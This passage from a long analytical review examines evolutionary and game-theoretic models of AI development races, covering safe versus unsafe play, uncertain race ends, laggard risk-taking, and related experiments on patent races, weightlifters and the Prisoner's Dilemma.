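where f₁ is the other member's payoff, f₂ is its own, and β is the intensity of selection. If β is zero, the choice is a coin toss. If β is large, members almost always copy the more successful strategy and almost never a less successful one. With a small probability μ, a member instead tries a strategy at random. As Han and colleagues explain in their 2020 paper, a population without this mutation would end up using a single strategy and could never leave it. With mutation, the population keeps moving, and the model's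 prediction is the share of time it spends in each state in the long run.

The main version has a population of 100, with β at 2 and μ at 0.02. At a maximum risk of 0.1, Always Unsafe is the most common strategy, and Pham and colleagues report that 99.2% of choices are Unsafe. At 0.6, the most common strategy is Conditionally Antisocial Safe, and they report that 98.0% of choices are Unsafe. Conditionally Antisocial Safe players are Unsafe in nearly every round because they mostly meet each other. At 0.9, Conditionally Safe is the most common strategy, and the reported share of Unsafe choices is 1.9%.

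The payoffs explain these changes. At a maximum risk p of 0.1, Always Unsafe earns 106.6 points against Conditionally Safe, while Conditionally Antisocial Safe earns only 86.8 because it keeps giving up its lead. At 0.6, constant Unsafe play is too risky, and Conditionally Antisocial Safe earns more than Always Unsafe against both Safe strategies. The paper reports that Conditionally Safe takes over when p passes about 0.6. This fits the exact payoffs, since above 0.61 Conditionally Safe earns more against Conditionally Antisocial Safe than Conditionally Antisocial Safe earns against itself.

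Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants' choices varied far less with the risk than this version predicts, and that the model matched those choices best with β at 0.01 and μ at 0.05. At that β, a member has only about a 60% chance of copying a strategy that earns 40 points more. The fitted model is therefore close to random imitation, and its agreement with the data is weak evidence that people used these particular four strategies.

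In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) raise the more general concern that researchers often select a few strategies by hand and that this selection can change the result. They find more cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with only three strategies (always cooperate, always defect, and cooperate first and then copy the other player's previous move) than in one with a complete set of similar strategies. They recommend including all strategies of the same complexity, at least as a check.

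A strategy that depends only on the rival's last choice consists of a first move, a reply to Safe and a reply to Unsafe. Each has two options, so there are eight such strategies, of which the paper uses four. The other four start with Safe or Unsafe and then either do the opposite of the rival's last choice or switch permanently to the other choice. By calculation from the published rules, the equilibrium at 0.9 still holds when any of these is added. The best of them against Conditionally Safe plays Unsafe once and then always Safe, earning about 53 points, less than 59.

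García and Traulsen also describe how reciprocity can break down from within. Players who always cooperate earn the same as those who reciprocate, so their number can grow by chance until defectors can exploit them. In the race at 0.9, Conditionally Antisocial Safe would begin to earn more than Always Safe and Conditionally Safe once Always Safe made up about a quarter of an otherwise Conditionally Safe population. This does little damage in the paper's model because Always Safe remains very rare, and Conditionally Safe does better than Conditionally Antisocial Safe once the latter has spread.

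Conditionally Safe is therefore fairly robust at 0.9 among simple strategies. It fails against a player who counts rounds.

### A lead that retaliation cannot take back

Suppose the maximum risk is 0.9, the end is uncertain and the rival is Conditionally Safe. A player plays Safe for four rounds and then Unsafe for the rest of the race. In round 5 the rival still plays Safe, so the player moves half a step ahead. From round 6 on, the rival copies the player and plays Unsafe too. Both advance 1.5 steps per round, and the rival stays half a step behind until the end.

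If the race ends after w rounds, the player has 96.4 + 2w points, including the prize, and has been Unsafe in w − 4 rounds. Its expected total for that length is therefore

(96.4 + 2w)(1 − 0.9(w − 4)/w)

This is 87.2 points if the race ends after round 5, 57.2 after round 9 and 38.2 after round 20. The average over all possible lengths is about 64.5, compared with 59 for mutual restraint. This calculation from the published rules means that the paper's Conditionally Safe equilibrium holds only among its four strategies. The player does better than under mutual restraint in races of up to eight rounds, which are 59% of races, and worse in longer ones.

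Retaliation cannot take away the player's lead, but it does hurt the player in two ways. It lowers the player's earnings from 2.4 to 2 points per round, which matters little. It also forces the player to remain Unsafe, because a single Safe round would let the rival draw level, and each further Unsafe round raises the chance of a setback.

García and Traulsen note that a copying strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma never beats an individual opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It can still do well when only a player's own total over many games counts. In a race with a prize for the winner, a copier loses the prize because it always concedes half a step.

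Han and colleagues had already found a similar result with their 2019 model. They included Conditionally Safe because reciprocity often supports cooperation, and they wanted to know whether it still would when the first company to be Unsafe gains an advantage. In a short race for a large prize, with Unsafe work again 1.5 times as fast, Safe play spreads only if the maximum risk is above about 0.78. The threshold is the same for companies that retaliate and for those that are always Safe. In their 2020 paper, they describe this outcome as contrary to the usual models of direct reciprocity.

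The uncertain end still matters to a player who plans to abandon mutual restraint. The next table, also calculated from the published rules, covers players who face a Conditionally Safe rival and switch permanently from Safe to Unsafe at some round. It gives the total for the best round to switch in each case.

| Maximum private risk | Known end, nine rounds | Uncertain end | Mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
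| 0.1 | 109.2 (from round 9) | 108.9 (from round 5) | 59 |
| 0.6 | 103.0 (from round 9) | 81.1 (from round 5) | 59 |
| 0.9 | 99.4 (from round 9) | 67.7 (from round 7) | 59 |

With a known end, the player can wait until the last round and take the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once. With an uncertain end, it has to guess when to start. If it starts too early, it must stay Unsafe for many rounds to keep its lead, and if it waits too long, the race may end while the two players are still level. At a maximum risk of 0.9, the uncertainty reduces the gain over mutual restraint from about 40 points to about 9. At 0.6, the gain falls by half, from 44 points to 22. At 0.1, it hardly changes, because the extra Unsafe rounds from starting early add very little risk.

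An uncertain end therefore weakens the temptation to defect most when the risk is high. The chance of another round matters mainly because the defector has to keep taking risks for as long as the race lasts, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it matters because the rival can use that round to punish.

Under these rules, the remaining gain means that two players who care only about their expected totals cannot both play Safe in every round in equilibrium, whether or not they know when the race ends. A rival's harshest reply is to play Unsafe in every later round, which Conditionally Safe already does to a player who stays Unsafe. No other retaliation, even if permanent, can therefore push that player's total below the figures in the table. Even at a maximum risk of 100%, a player who starts playing Unsafe in round 7 would earn about 64.7 points. There may be equilibria in which both players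 are Safe for most of the race, but in any equilibrium there must be some chance that one of them turns Unsafe before it ends.

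## Expected length, and races that unsafe work brings to an end sooner

So far, the expected length has stayed at nine rounds and only players' knowledge of the end has changed. A longer race changes their incentives even if their knowledge stays the same. In the game of Fernández Domingos and Han, the prize is 100 points however long the race runs, while round earnings add up. Suppose the expected length rises from nine rounds to 50, and each player chooses either Safe or Unsafe for the whole race. Two Unsafe players then earn more than two Safe players at any maximum risk below 0.33, up from 0.13 in the nine-round race. But Safe becomes the better reply to an Unsafe rival once the maximum risk passes 0.80, down from 0.92. These figures follow from the published rules and do not depend on whether players know when the race will end.

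Expected length matters here because it changes how much the prize counts against the earnings along the way.

### A race with a set number of steps

Han and colleagues built their 2019 model, published in a journal in 2020, around this balance. Two teams each need W development steps to reach the goal. A Safe team completes one step per round and an Unsafe team completes s steps, so the Unsafe team needs W/s rounds. If W is 90 and s is 1.5, a Safe team takes 90 rounds and an Unsafe team takes 60. The first team to reach the goal wins a prize B, and teams that reach it together share the prize.

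The round payoffs are the same as before, where b is the 4 points the teams share each round, and p is again the maximum private risk. An Unsafe team also has a fixed probability of being detected in each round. If it is detected, it earns nothing that round and a Safe rival receives all of b. When this probability is one half, an Unsafe team facing a Safe one earns an average of 1.2 points a round, and the Safe team earns 1.8.

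Han and colleagues distinguish short races, in which the prize per step, B/W, is far larger than b, from long races, in which it is far smaller. They mostly use a prize of 10,000 points, which is 100 points per step (25 times b) over 100 steps and 0.01 points per step over a million. Whether a race counts as short therefore depends on the prize as well as the number of steps, and a race of 100 steps for a prize of 10 points would count as long.

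### Short races and the dilemma zone

In a short race, the round earnings are small enough to leave out. Two Safe teams each get half the prize after W rounds, an average of B/(2W) per round. Two Unsafe teams get half the prize after W/s rounds, an average of sB/(2W), but each keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Two Safe teams therefore do better if

B/(2W) > (1 − p) × sB/(2W)

which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 when s is 1.5.

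Whether safety spreads is a separate question. For a population that imitates success, Han and colleagues ask which strategy is risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more on average against an even mix of the two. An Always Safe team gets half the prize against its own kind and nothing to speak of against an Unsafe team. An Unsafe team gets the whole prize against a Safe team and half against another Unsafe team, if no setback follows. Safe is risk-dominant if

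B/(2W) > (1 − p) × (sB/W + sB/(2W))

The right-hand side is 3s(1 − p) times the left, so the condition is p > 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78 when s is 1.5. The two bounds mark off three zones:

| Maximum private risk, with s = 1.5 | Better for both teams | What spreads | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Compliance |

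Han and colleagues see a case for regulation only in the dilemma zone. This zone grows with more teams, because a single Unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the Safe ones. The upper bound for N teams is 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five teams, the upper bound is 0.94, while the lower bound stays at 0.33.

The lower bound depends on comparing earnings per round instead of per race. Two Unsafe teams share the same prize as two Safe teams but get it sooner, and in a per-round average, a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time counts as one and a half times as large. Averaging per round suits teams that can go straight on to another race of the same kind. If there is only one race, and its prize is worth the same whenever it comes, s drops out of both conditions. Two Safe teams then do better than two Unsafe teams at any risk above zero, safety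 spreads when the risk is above 0.67, and the innovation zone disappears. The game that ends by a die roll uses total earnings, and the same comparison of Always Safe with Always Unsafe there gives a threshold of 0.66.

The policy advice depends on whether an earlier prize is worth more than a later one. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares sanctioning all Unsafe teams with sanctioning only those that break a voluntary safety pledge. Sanctioning all Unsafe teams reduces Unsafe work in the dilemma zone, but also in the innovation zone, where he considers the reduction over-regulation. Sanctioning only pledge-breakers avoids most of this over-regulation. But if an earlier prize is worth no more than a later one, sanctioning all Unsafe teams sacrifices much less.

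### Why safety spreads in long races

The thresholds in the next table follow from the 2019 payoffs, with a prize of 10,000 and no detection. The statement at the head of each column is true when the maximum private risk is above the number given.

| Steps to the goal | Two Safe teams earn more than two Unsafe | Always Safe is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe | Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe |
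|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2,500 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

Always Safe does somewhat better as the race gets longer, and Conditionally Safe does much better. In a short race, a Conditionally Safe team falls behind an Unsafe rival in round 1 and loses the prize as a result. In a long race, the prize matters little, and one poor round among hundreds of thousands makes almost no difference.

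In races of about 10,000 steps or more, Conditionally Safe can spread even at risk levels where two Unsafe teams would earn more than two Safe ones. This reverses the dilemma in short races, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking. Detection can also favour safe work where unsafe work would earn more. If an Unsafe team has a 60% chance of being found out each round, Always Safe is risk-dominant at any setback risk, including 0.1, where two Unsafe teams would average 1.15 points a round and two Safe teams only 1. Han and colleagues therefore suggest less monitoring in such cases.

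There are two reasons to be careful with this advice. Han and colleagues define "social welfare" as the teams' average payoff, which excludes harm to anyone outside the race. They also make the setback risk depend on the share of rounds that are Unsafe, not their number, so a million Unsafe rounds are no more dangerous than 100 if the share is the same. If each Unsafe round instead carried its own 1% chance of a setback, the total risk would be 63% over 100 rounds and practically 100% over a million.

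The threshold for Conditionally Safe is low partly because the model's payoffs exempt a Conditionally Safe team from setback risk when it meets an Unsafe rival, even though it then plays Unsafe in every round but the first. If it bore the same risk as its rival, its threshold in the longest race would be 0.50 instead of 0.25, exactly the level at which safety becomes better for both. Han and colleagues get the same figure in a variant where a disaster also wipes out the rival's earnings, and they take it as a sign that shared risk reduces the need for regulation in long races. It also means that, without detection, the supposed excess of safety depends on who bears the loss from a setback.

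The advice for short races is better supported, because the dilemma zone remains under both ways of counting the prize. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022), writing for general readers, concluded that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate.

### Rivals with unequal connections

These results assume that every team is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed Always Safe and Always Unsafe teams on networks, where each team races against its neighbours and copies the successful ones. On a square grid, where each team has four neighbours, the outcome was almost the same as without a network. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most teams have few, Unsafe work in short races became much rarer in the dilemma zone. Unsafe work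 fell most where a team's rivals also tended to race against each other.

The effect nearly vanished when the researchers divided each team's earnings by its number of links, so it depends on hubs earning more in total because they compete in more races. A likely reason is that neighbours copy a hub whatever it does. With a maximum risk of 0.5 and 100 steps, a Safe hub whose neighbours have become Safe earns about 51 points a round from each of them, while an Unsafe hub with Unsafe neighbours earns about 38 from each.

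Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some hubs permanently Safe. In long races, fixing only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to turn everyone Safe, including at low risk levels where this reduced average earnings. The paper is inconsistent about long races without permanently Safe teams. One heading describes unsafe development as less viable in both short and long races, but the text reports more of it in long races, sometimes even where safety would earn more. The benefit in short races requires a large and very unequal field. Five firms that all compete directly with each other are closer to the case in which the network made no difference.

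### A random length that enters as an average

In their January 2021 journal paper on incentives, Han and colleagues made the race's length random, with a constant probability ω of continuing after each round. The payoffs depend on length only through its average, W = 1/(1 − ω), so in this model a race with ω = 0.99 is the same game as a race of exactly 100 rounds. The model's results therefore concern expected length, not uncertainty. Using only the average makes no difference for teams that are always Safe or always Unsafe, and the model has no teams that wait for the right moment to turn Unsafe.

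The payoffs also imply that the stopping probability depends on what the players do, although the description of ω leaves this out. An Unsafe team collects the prize at an average rate of sB/W per round, so it must finish in W/s rounds on average. If ω is 0.9, two Safe teams need ten rounds on average, but an Unsafe team needs 6.7, so its chance of finishing in any round is 15% instead of 10%.

### A finish line instead of a die

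When a die ends the race, an Unsafe player gets ahead, but the race lasts as long as it would have anyway. With a finish line nine steps away and s at 1.5, one Unsafe team ends the race for everybody after six rounds instead of nine. A Safe rival loses three rounds of earnings and, more importantly, three rounds in which it could have responded. Retaliation also shortens the race. If two teams have 30 steps left and both turn Unsafe, only 20 rounds remain. A regulator who needs a fixed number of months to act has the same problem, because the unsafe races it has to catch are the ones that end sooner.

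If the market closes when the race ends, the winner also gives up what it would have earned in the rounds it skips. In a short race this loss is small compared with the prize. Over a million steps, an Unsafe team facing a Safe one would finish about 333,000 rounds early and give up some 800,000 points for a prize of 10,000. It would do better to stop just before the finish line and keep selling. This loss doesn't show up in the per-round averages, so the long-race results make most sense for firms that go on earning at a similar rate after the race.

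A finish line at a known distance also brings back something like a known last round. Two teams that have each completed eight of nine Safe steps both know that one step remains. A team that takes it at Unsafe speed arrives a third of a round before a Safe rival and wins the whole prize. Neither team can be sure how many rounds the race will take, since that depends on the other, but this uncertainty doesn't deter them from speeding up at the end. Players have to be unsure of the distance itself for that to happen.

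Players can also delay the end by slowing each other down. In the incentives paper, a Safe team can sanction an Unsafe rival by giving up some of its own speed. Suppose the goal is 100 steps away and the sanction takes half a step per round from both teams. The Unsafe team still wins, but it needs 99.5 rounds instead of about 67. If the sanction takes 1.5 steps or more from each, neither team makes any progress and the race never ends. Han and colleagues show that, for a large enough prize, teams willing to sanction this heavily are risk-dominant over Always Unsafe throughout the dilemma zone. When the two types meet, neither reaches the goal, and the Safe team's precautions keep reducing its payoff.

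### When players disagree about the distance

In all these models, the teams share one value of W, or one average. Han and colleagues mention surveys in which experts' expectations differ widely between fields and regions, but they use this to justify studying different races rather than different beliefs within one race. The claims below about disagreement are inferences from their payoffs.

Suppose the maximum risk is 0.6 and there is no detection. One team believes the goal is 100 steps away, and its rival believes it is a million steps away. The first team expects a short race, in which Unsafe does well, so it starts Unsafe. The rival expects a long race, in which Conditionally Safe does well, so it starts Safe and then copies the first team's previous move. Both teams are therefore Unsafe from round 2 on, even if the first team is wrong about the length of the race. The rival could prevent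 this only by convincing the first team that the goal is far away.

The 2019 paper leaves such effects to future work, although it notes that talk of how close general AI is could strongly influence the race. The abstract of Han and colleagues' journal version suggests that belief in a race can make it real through its consequences. In a race with a finish line, teams that wrongly expect an early end and turn Unsafe do bring the end closer, but only by a limited amount, which is at most a third of the race's length when s = 1.5.

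Regulators also have beliefs about W. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, wrote that an AI able to do anything humans do would probably take very long, while self-driving cars would outperform average drivers much sooner. In the model, the first race would be long and the second short. At a maximum risk of 0.4 and with no detection, what a regulator should do depends on which kind of race it expects. Over 100 steps, Unsafe spreads although Safe would be better for both teams, so the regulator should restrain the teams. Over a million steps, Conditionally Safe can spread although Unsafe would give a higher payoff, so it should encourage risk.

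When a forecast includes both short and long races, its average can hide the fact that they call for opposite policies. If the goal is equally likely to be 100 steps away or a million, the expected distance is about 500,000 steps, well inside the long regime. A regulator who used only that figure would encourage risk-taking, even though there is a one in two chance that the race is short and the teams need restraint.

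## When leaders and laggards take their risks

Rivals seldom stay level for long, and the same risk is worth more to the one behind than to the one ahead. Suppose one round remains and one firm trails by a step. Each firm can either advance one step safely or try a shortcut, with a 25% chance of gaining 2.5 steps and a 75% chance of gaining nothing. The shortcut yields only 0.625 steps on average, so a firm without a rival would avoid it. But the laggard is certain to lose if both firms play safely, and the shortcut gives it a 25% chance of winning. If the leader tried the shortcut against a safe rival, it would have a 75% chance of ending up level, and its expected winnings would fall from the whole prize to 62.5% of it.

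The prize depends only on who is ahead, so a laggard loses nothing by falling from one step behind to two, and a leader gains nothing by stretching its lead from one step to three. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* generally recommends maximising variability in a weak position and minimising it in a strong one, although an intermediate level is best in some contests.

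A laggard also needs its luck to differ from the leader's. If both firms follow the same research path, and it succeeds or fails for both together, the gap never closes. If the laggard instead takes a separate path with a 40% chance of success, while the leader's path has a 60% chance, the laggard gains when its own path succeeds and the leader's fails, which happens 16% of the time. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, shows that laggards choose less promising paths for this reason, and that the leader's advantage therefore tends to grow.

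In the game of Fernández Domingos and Han, by contrast, Unsafe work increases speed but not variance. Only a player who wins or ties faces the setback, so a laggard that takes risks to catch up and fails is no worse off for having taken them.

### Catching up before an unknown end

Suppose a laggard is one step behind a rival that always plays Safe. Each Unsafe round gains the laggard half a step, so two bring it level and three put it ahead. If both players know that five rounds remain, the laggard can play Unsafe in any three of them, and can wait until the third round to start.

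Now suppose the race has a 20% chance of stopping after each round. The expected number of rounds left is still five, but the laggard is no longer guaranteed three. If it starts now, it finishes ahead only if the race continues after each of the next two rounds, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Each round of delay multiplies that probability by 0.8.

| Rounds of delay | Ahead, five rounds known | Ahead, uncertain end | Level, uncertain end | Behind, uncertain end |
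|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 51% | 13% | 36% |
| 2 | 100% | 41% | 10% | 49% |
| 3 | 0% (level) | 33% | 8% | 59% |

When the end is uncertain, the laggard takes its risks earlier but not more often. With five known rounds, it plays Unsafe three times. With the uncertain end, it plays Unsafe for up to three rounds and then returns to Safe. It always plays the first of these rounds, but reaches the second with a probability of only 80% and the third with 64%, so it plays Unsafe 2.44 times on average.

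Delay reduces the expected score slightly less when the setback is included. In one example under the published rules, a player is in round 5 against a rival who was Unsafe in two of the first four rounds and will be Safe from now on. With a maximum private risk of 0.9, starting Unsafe play at once is worth 60.8 points on average, and starting a round later is worth 52.1. That is a fall of 14%, compared with 20% when the setback is left out. The fall is smaller because the later starter wins only in longer races, where three Unsafe rounds are a smaller share of the total. Both scores are far above the 8.2 points for staying Safe and finishing second.

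### When the leader responds

A leader that sees the laggard speeding up can respond by copying the laggard's previous choice. The laggard then recovers half a step in the first round and nothing after that, so a lead of one full step is secure whether or not anybody knows which round will be the last.

Holding the lead can require much more risk, though. Suppose the same position arises in a race of nine known rounds, with five left and a maximum risk of 0.9. If the laggard stays Safe, the leader can too. The leader then finishes with two Unsafe rounds out of nine, a 20% chance of a setback and an expected 89.4 points. If the laggard plays Unsafe in all five remaining rounds, the leader has to play Unsafe in four of them to stay ahead. Its chance of a setback rises to 60%, and its expected total falls to 46.2. The laggard still finishes second, but with 13.6 points instead of the 8.2 it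 would get by staying Safe. So the laggard gains by chasing even when the chase is bound to fail, and the leader bears most of the danger this creates.

When progress itself is a gamble, a laggard that knows the end date does better to gamble late, because the leader then has no time to respond. Suppose each firm can try a bold project once, with a 25% chance of taking the lead, and both know that five rounds remain. If the laggard tries early and succeeds, its rival still has time to try its own project, so the laggard's chance of winning is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. If the laggard waits until the last round, its chance is 25%.

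With a 20% stopping probability, nobody can plan to move last. A laggard that tries at once has a 0.25 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.25) = 20% chance of winning, and each round of waiting cuts that chance by a fifth, so it gambles at the start instead of the end. Total risk-taking is also slightly higher in this case, with 1.2 expected attempts compared with one under the known end, because the overtaken rival sometimes has time to gamble too. Whether uncertainty adds risk therefore depends on how much time it leaves for replies as well as how soon the laggard gambles.

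### Models of races without a fixed last round

Much of the older theory concerns effort, meaning how much a firm spends. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, study a race with no final date, in which only the gap between the firms matters and a firm wins by getting far enough ahead. They find that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reach similar conclusions for a race that ends when one firm completes two stages, each of uncertain duration. Neither result establishes who takes more risk, since a firm can spend heavily on a cautious project or very little on a risky one.

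*Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* lets firms choose both how much to invest and how much risk to take in a two-stage race. The leader invests more, and the laggard is more likely to pick the riskier of two paths that take the same effort on average. Cabral's *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (2003) extends the argument to a race with infinitely many periods and gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard chooses the risky one.

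*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) drops the final prize as well. Players compete indefinitely and receive payoffs at every moment that depend on how far ahead or behind they are. Their choices affect the variance of the gap between them but not its average movement. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks while they are close, so one of them soon becomes dominant. In that case, the pair takes the most risk when nearly tied, because the leader is not yet playing safe.

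*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) presents the model closest to a race that stops at random. The race ends at a constant rate λ, and whoever is ahead then wins the prize P. Both players pay a running cost c while they compete, and either can drop out permanently. They choose between a safe move, which gives steady progress, and a risky move, which gives random progress that may be faster or slower on average.

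Liu finds that the follower takes the risky move, however poor that move's average return, until it is so far behind that it drops out. It gains nothing by waiting to take the risk, because the stopping rate is constant. If the risky move is no faster than the safe one on average, the leader always plays safe. If it is much faster, both players always use it. If it is only somewhat faster, the leader plays safe while its lead is small but takes risks once the follower is close to giving up, because a lucky step would make the follower drop out. This exception to the rule that leaders avoid variance arises because the follower can leave.

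The stopping rate affects how long a follower persists. When the risky and safe moves are equally fast on average, solving Liu's equations gives a drop-out gap of

k = σ/√(2(r + λ)) × arccosh((φ + √(φ² + 8))/4), with φ = λP/c

where σ measures the spread of the risky move, r is the rate at which players discount the future, and arccosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine. The table uses a prize of 100 points, a running cost of 2 points a round, a spread of one step a round and a discount rate of 1%.

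| Expected rounds left | Gap at which the follower drops out, in steps |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2.8 |

A shorter expected race can produce either more desperate gambling or less. When the end is remote, the running costs use up the prize, so the follower has little reason to chase. A nearer end makes the race more profitable, so the follower persists at larger gaps. If the end is very near, the follower probably won't catch up in time, so it again gives up at a smaller gap.

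### Gambling without seeing the rival

Players may gamble even when neither is known to be behind. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) tested Seel and Strack's 2013 model, in which two players each watch the value of their own project move at random and decline on average. A player can stop at any time and keep the current value, but has to stop if it reaches zero. The player with the higher final value wins. There is no deadline, and neither player sees the other's project.

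If both players stopped immediately, each would win half the time. But a player whose rival stops immediately can do better by continuing until its own project's value has risen slightly. In the experiment, projects started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 every quarter of a second, with a 47% chance of moving up. A player who waits for either 16 or zero reaches 16 about 87% of the time. It then always wins, although its average final value falls from 15 to 13.9. Stopping immediately is therefore not an equilibrium, and both players gamble on projects that lose value on average.

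The 240 students in the experiment each played ten such contests. They also played ten rounds alone, where the chance of a prize was simply the final value divided by 30, so that the best plan was to stop immediately. The experimenters imposed a limit of 90 seconds, which they argue should not affect the predicted behaviour. These are the results for the last five rounds of each kind:

| Chance of moving up | Did not stop at once, contest | Did not stop at once, alone | Average final value, contest | Average final value, alone |
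|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| 47.0% | 82.0% | 79.2% | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| 33.8% | 26.2% | 36.2% | 14.7 | 14.4 |

The contest results have roughly the shape that the theory predicts, with the largest losses when the decline is moderate, because a steep decline discourages gambling and gambling loses little when the decline is slight. But students gambled almost as much when they had no rival to beat. Embrey and colleagues suggest that some people simply like taking the risk. Researchers who find laggards taking risks therefore need to know what the same people would do alone, or at least when they are level.

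Embrey and colleagues cite a one-shot experiment by Nieken and Sliwka (2010) in which one player had a head start and both chose between high and low risk. As predicted, players who were behind tended to take more risk.

### Weightlifters just behind the leaders

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, measured risk separately from its outcome by using the weights that weightlifters announce before each attempt. Athletes have six attempts, three in each of two lifts. A heavier weight counts for more, but the attempt is more likely to fail. The data contain 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Because ranks change during a competition, they could compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same occasion.

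Risk rises from first place to sixth and then falls. Athletes in sixth place announce at least 1.8 kg more than in first, about half the average increase from one attempt to the next. Below 17th place, the announced weight does not differ significantly from that in first. The biggest jumps between neighbouring ranks are from first to second and from third to fourth, where a medal is at stake. Athletes also announce 1.2 kg more when the rival above is close and the one below is far away, and 1.2 kg less in the opposite case.

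This is good evidence that rank affects risk-taking, but the effect is modest. By the paper's estimates, an extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so an extra 1.8 kg lowers it by about two points. Because everyone knows there are six attempts, the study cannot show whether an unknown end would lead lifters to make the heavier attempts earlier.

Laggards do not always behave this way. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams that started the second of two stages either ahead or behind. Theory predicts that teams behind at the final stage will take extra risk, but the data did not support this. In *Hold or roll*, Stein, Rapoport and Seale (2013) ran three experiments on races to a goal in which players either keep their progress and pass the turn or continue and risk a temporary setback. Players were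 too cautious compared with the equilibrium. This bias was much smaller when they had to decide in advance how long to continue, so part of the caution seems to come from facing the risk again at each step.

### When laggards give up

A follower that cannot realistically catch up may save its money instead of gambling. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a firm competes hard when it has a chance of pulling ahead. If the leader can guarantee that it stays ahead, the follower should drop out, and a tiny head start may then decide the race.

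Kassab and Xie test this with patent races in the laboratory. Their 94 participants competed in 470 races to a target of 16 knowledge points. In each round, a player could buy nothing, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8, and if both players invested, each got an extra point. The winner received 20. No random draw could end the race, so the number of rounds depended only on the players' choices. Because investment always produced progress, the experiment measures persistence rather than willingness to accept variance.

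In theory, a follower two or more points behind should stop investing. Participants gave up more gradually:

| Follower's gap | No investment | Low investment | High investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 points | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 4 points | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Followers who were five or more points behind invested nothing in about 94% of cases. A follower who chases from two points behind closes the gap by a point a round if the leader invests at the low level. But leaders who were two points ahead chose the high level 73% of the time, and players who started a race as leaders won about 95% of the time.

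Followers also learned to give up, investing less in the second half of a session than in the first. Half the sessions began with long races and half with short ones. Followers' average investment level (on a scale from 0 to 2) fell from 1.10 to 0.95 in sessions that began with long races and from 0.97 to 0.59 in the others. Experience seems to have affected their investment more than the distance to the target did.

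An earlier test of Harris and Vickers's theory was less favourable. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. Tied players invested more near the end of the race, but investment rose with progress throughout, so the approaching finish may not have been the cause. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they neared the finish. A visible finish can therefore lead players to compete even when none has fallen behind.

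Giving up makes sense in these patent races because it saves money, but it saves nothing in Fernández Domingos and Han's game. A company that can't catch up still earns more each round from Unsafe than from Safe, without any risk of a setback. If it were far enough behind to stop investing in a patent race, it would play Unsafe in every remaining round of this game. So participants who turn to Unsafe after falling behind may be gambling for the prize, or they may have given up on it and be collecting the higher round payments.

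## Experiments that vary what players know about the end

To test whether an uncertain end changes behaviour, an experimenter needs two groups that play the same game for the same average number of rounds, with only one group knowing which round is the last. Researchers have made this comparison in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in contests for a prize, and in games in which a group must act together to prevent a loss. Players do not build up a lead towards a final prize in any of these games, so the experiments test only parts of the theory of races.

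### Separating uncertainty from length

If people cooperate more when a game has an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it has a 50% chance, the cause may simply be that they expect a longer game. Neither group knows which round will be the last, but the first expects five rounds on average and the second expects two. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, the experimenter has to compare the random game that averages five rounds with a game that players know will last exactly five.

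Even then, only round 1 gives a clean comparison, as Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2018) point out in *Indefinitely Repeated Contests*. Both groups expect five rounds at that point. At the start of round 2, the group with the random end still expects five more rounds, while the other group knows that four remain.

An average over all rounds can hide an effect of uncertainty. If everybody with a known end cooperates in rounds 1 to 4 and defects in round 5, while 80% of players with a random end cooperate in every round, both groups average 80% cooperation. Such an average also gives more weight to long matches (a match is one repeated game against one partner). In the longer random games that Brookins and colleagues ran, two of the ten matches took up 25 of the 51 rounds.

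### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, ran games with a random end and different expected lengths, along with games of the same lengths with a known end. His results mostly agree with the theory, which predicts more cooperation when the expected game is longer and at least as much with a random end as with a known one. Brookins and colleagues based their experiment on his design.

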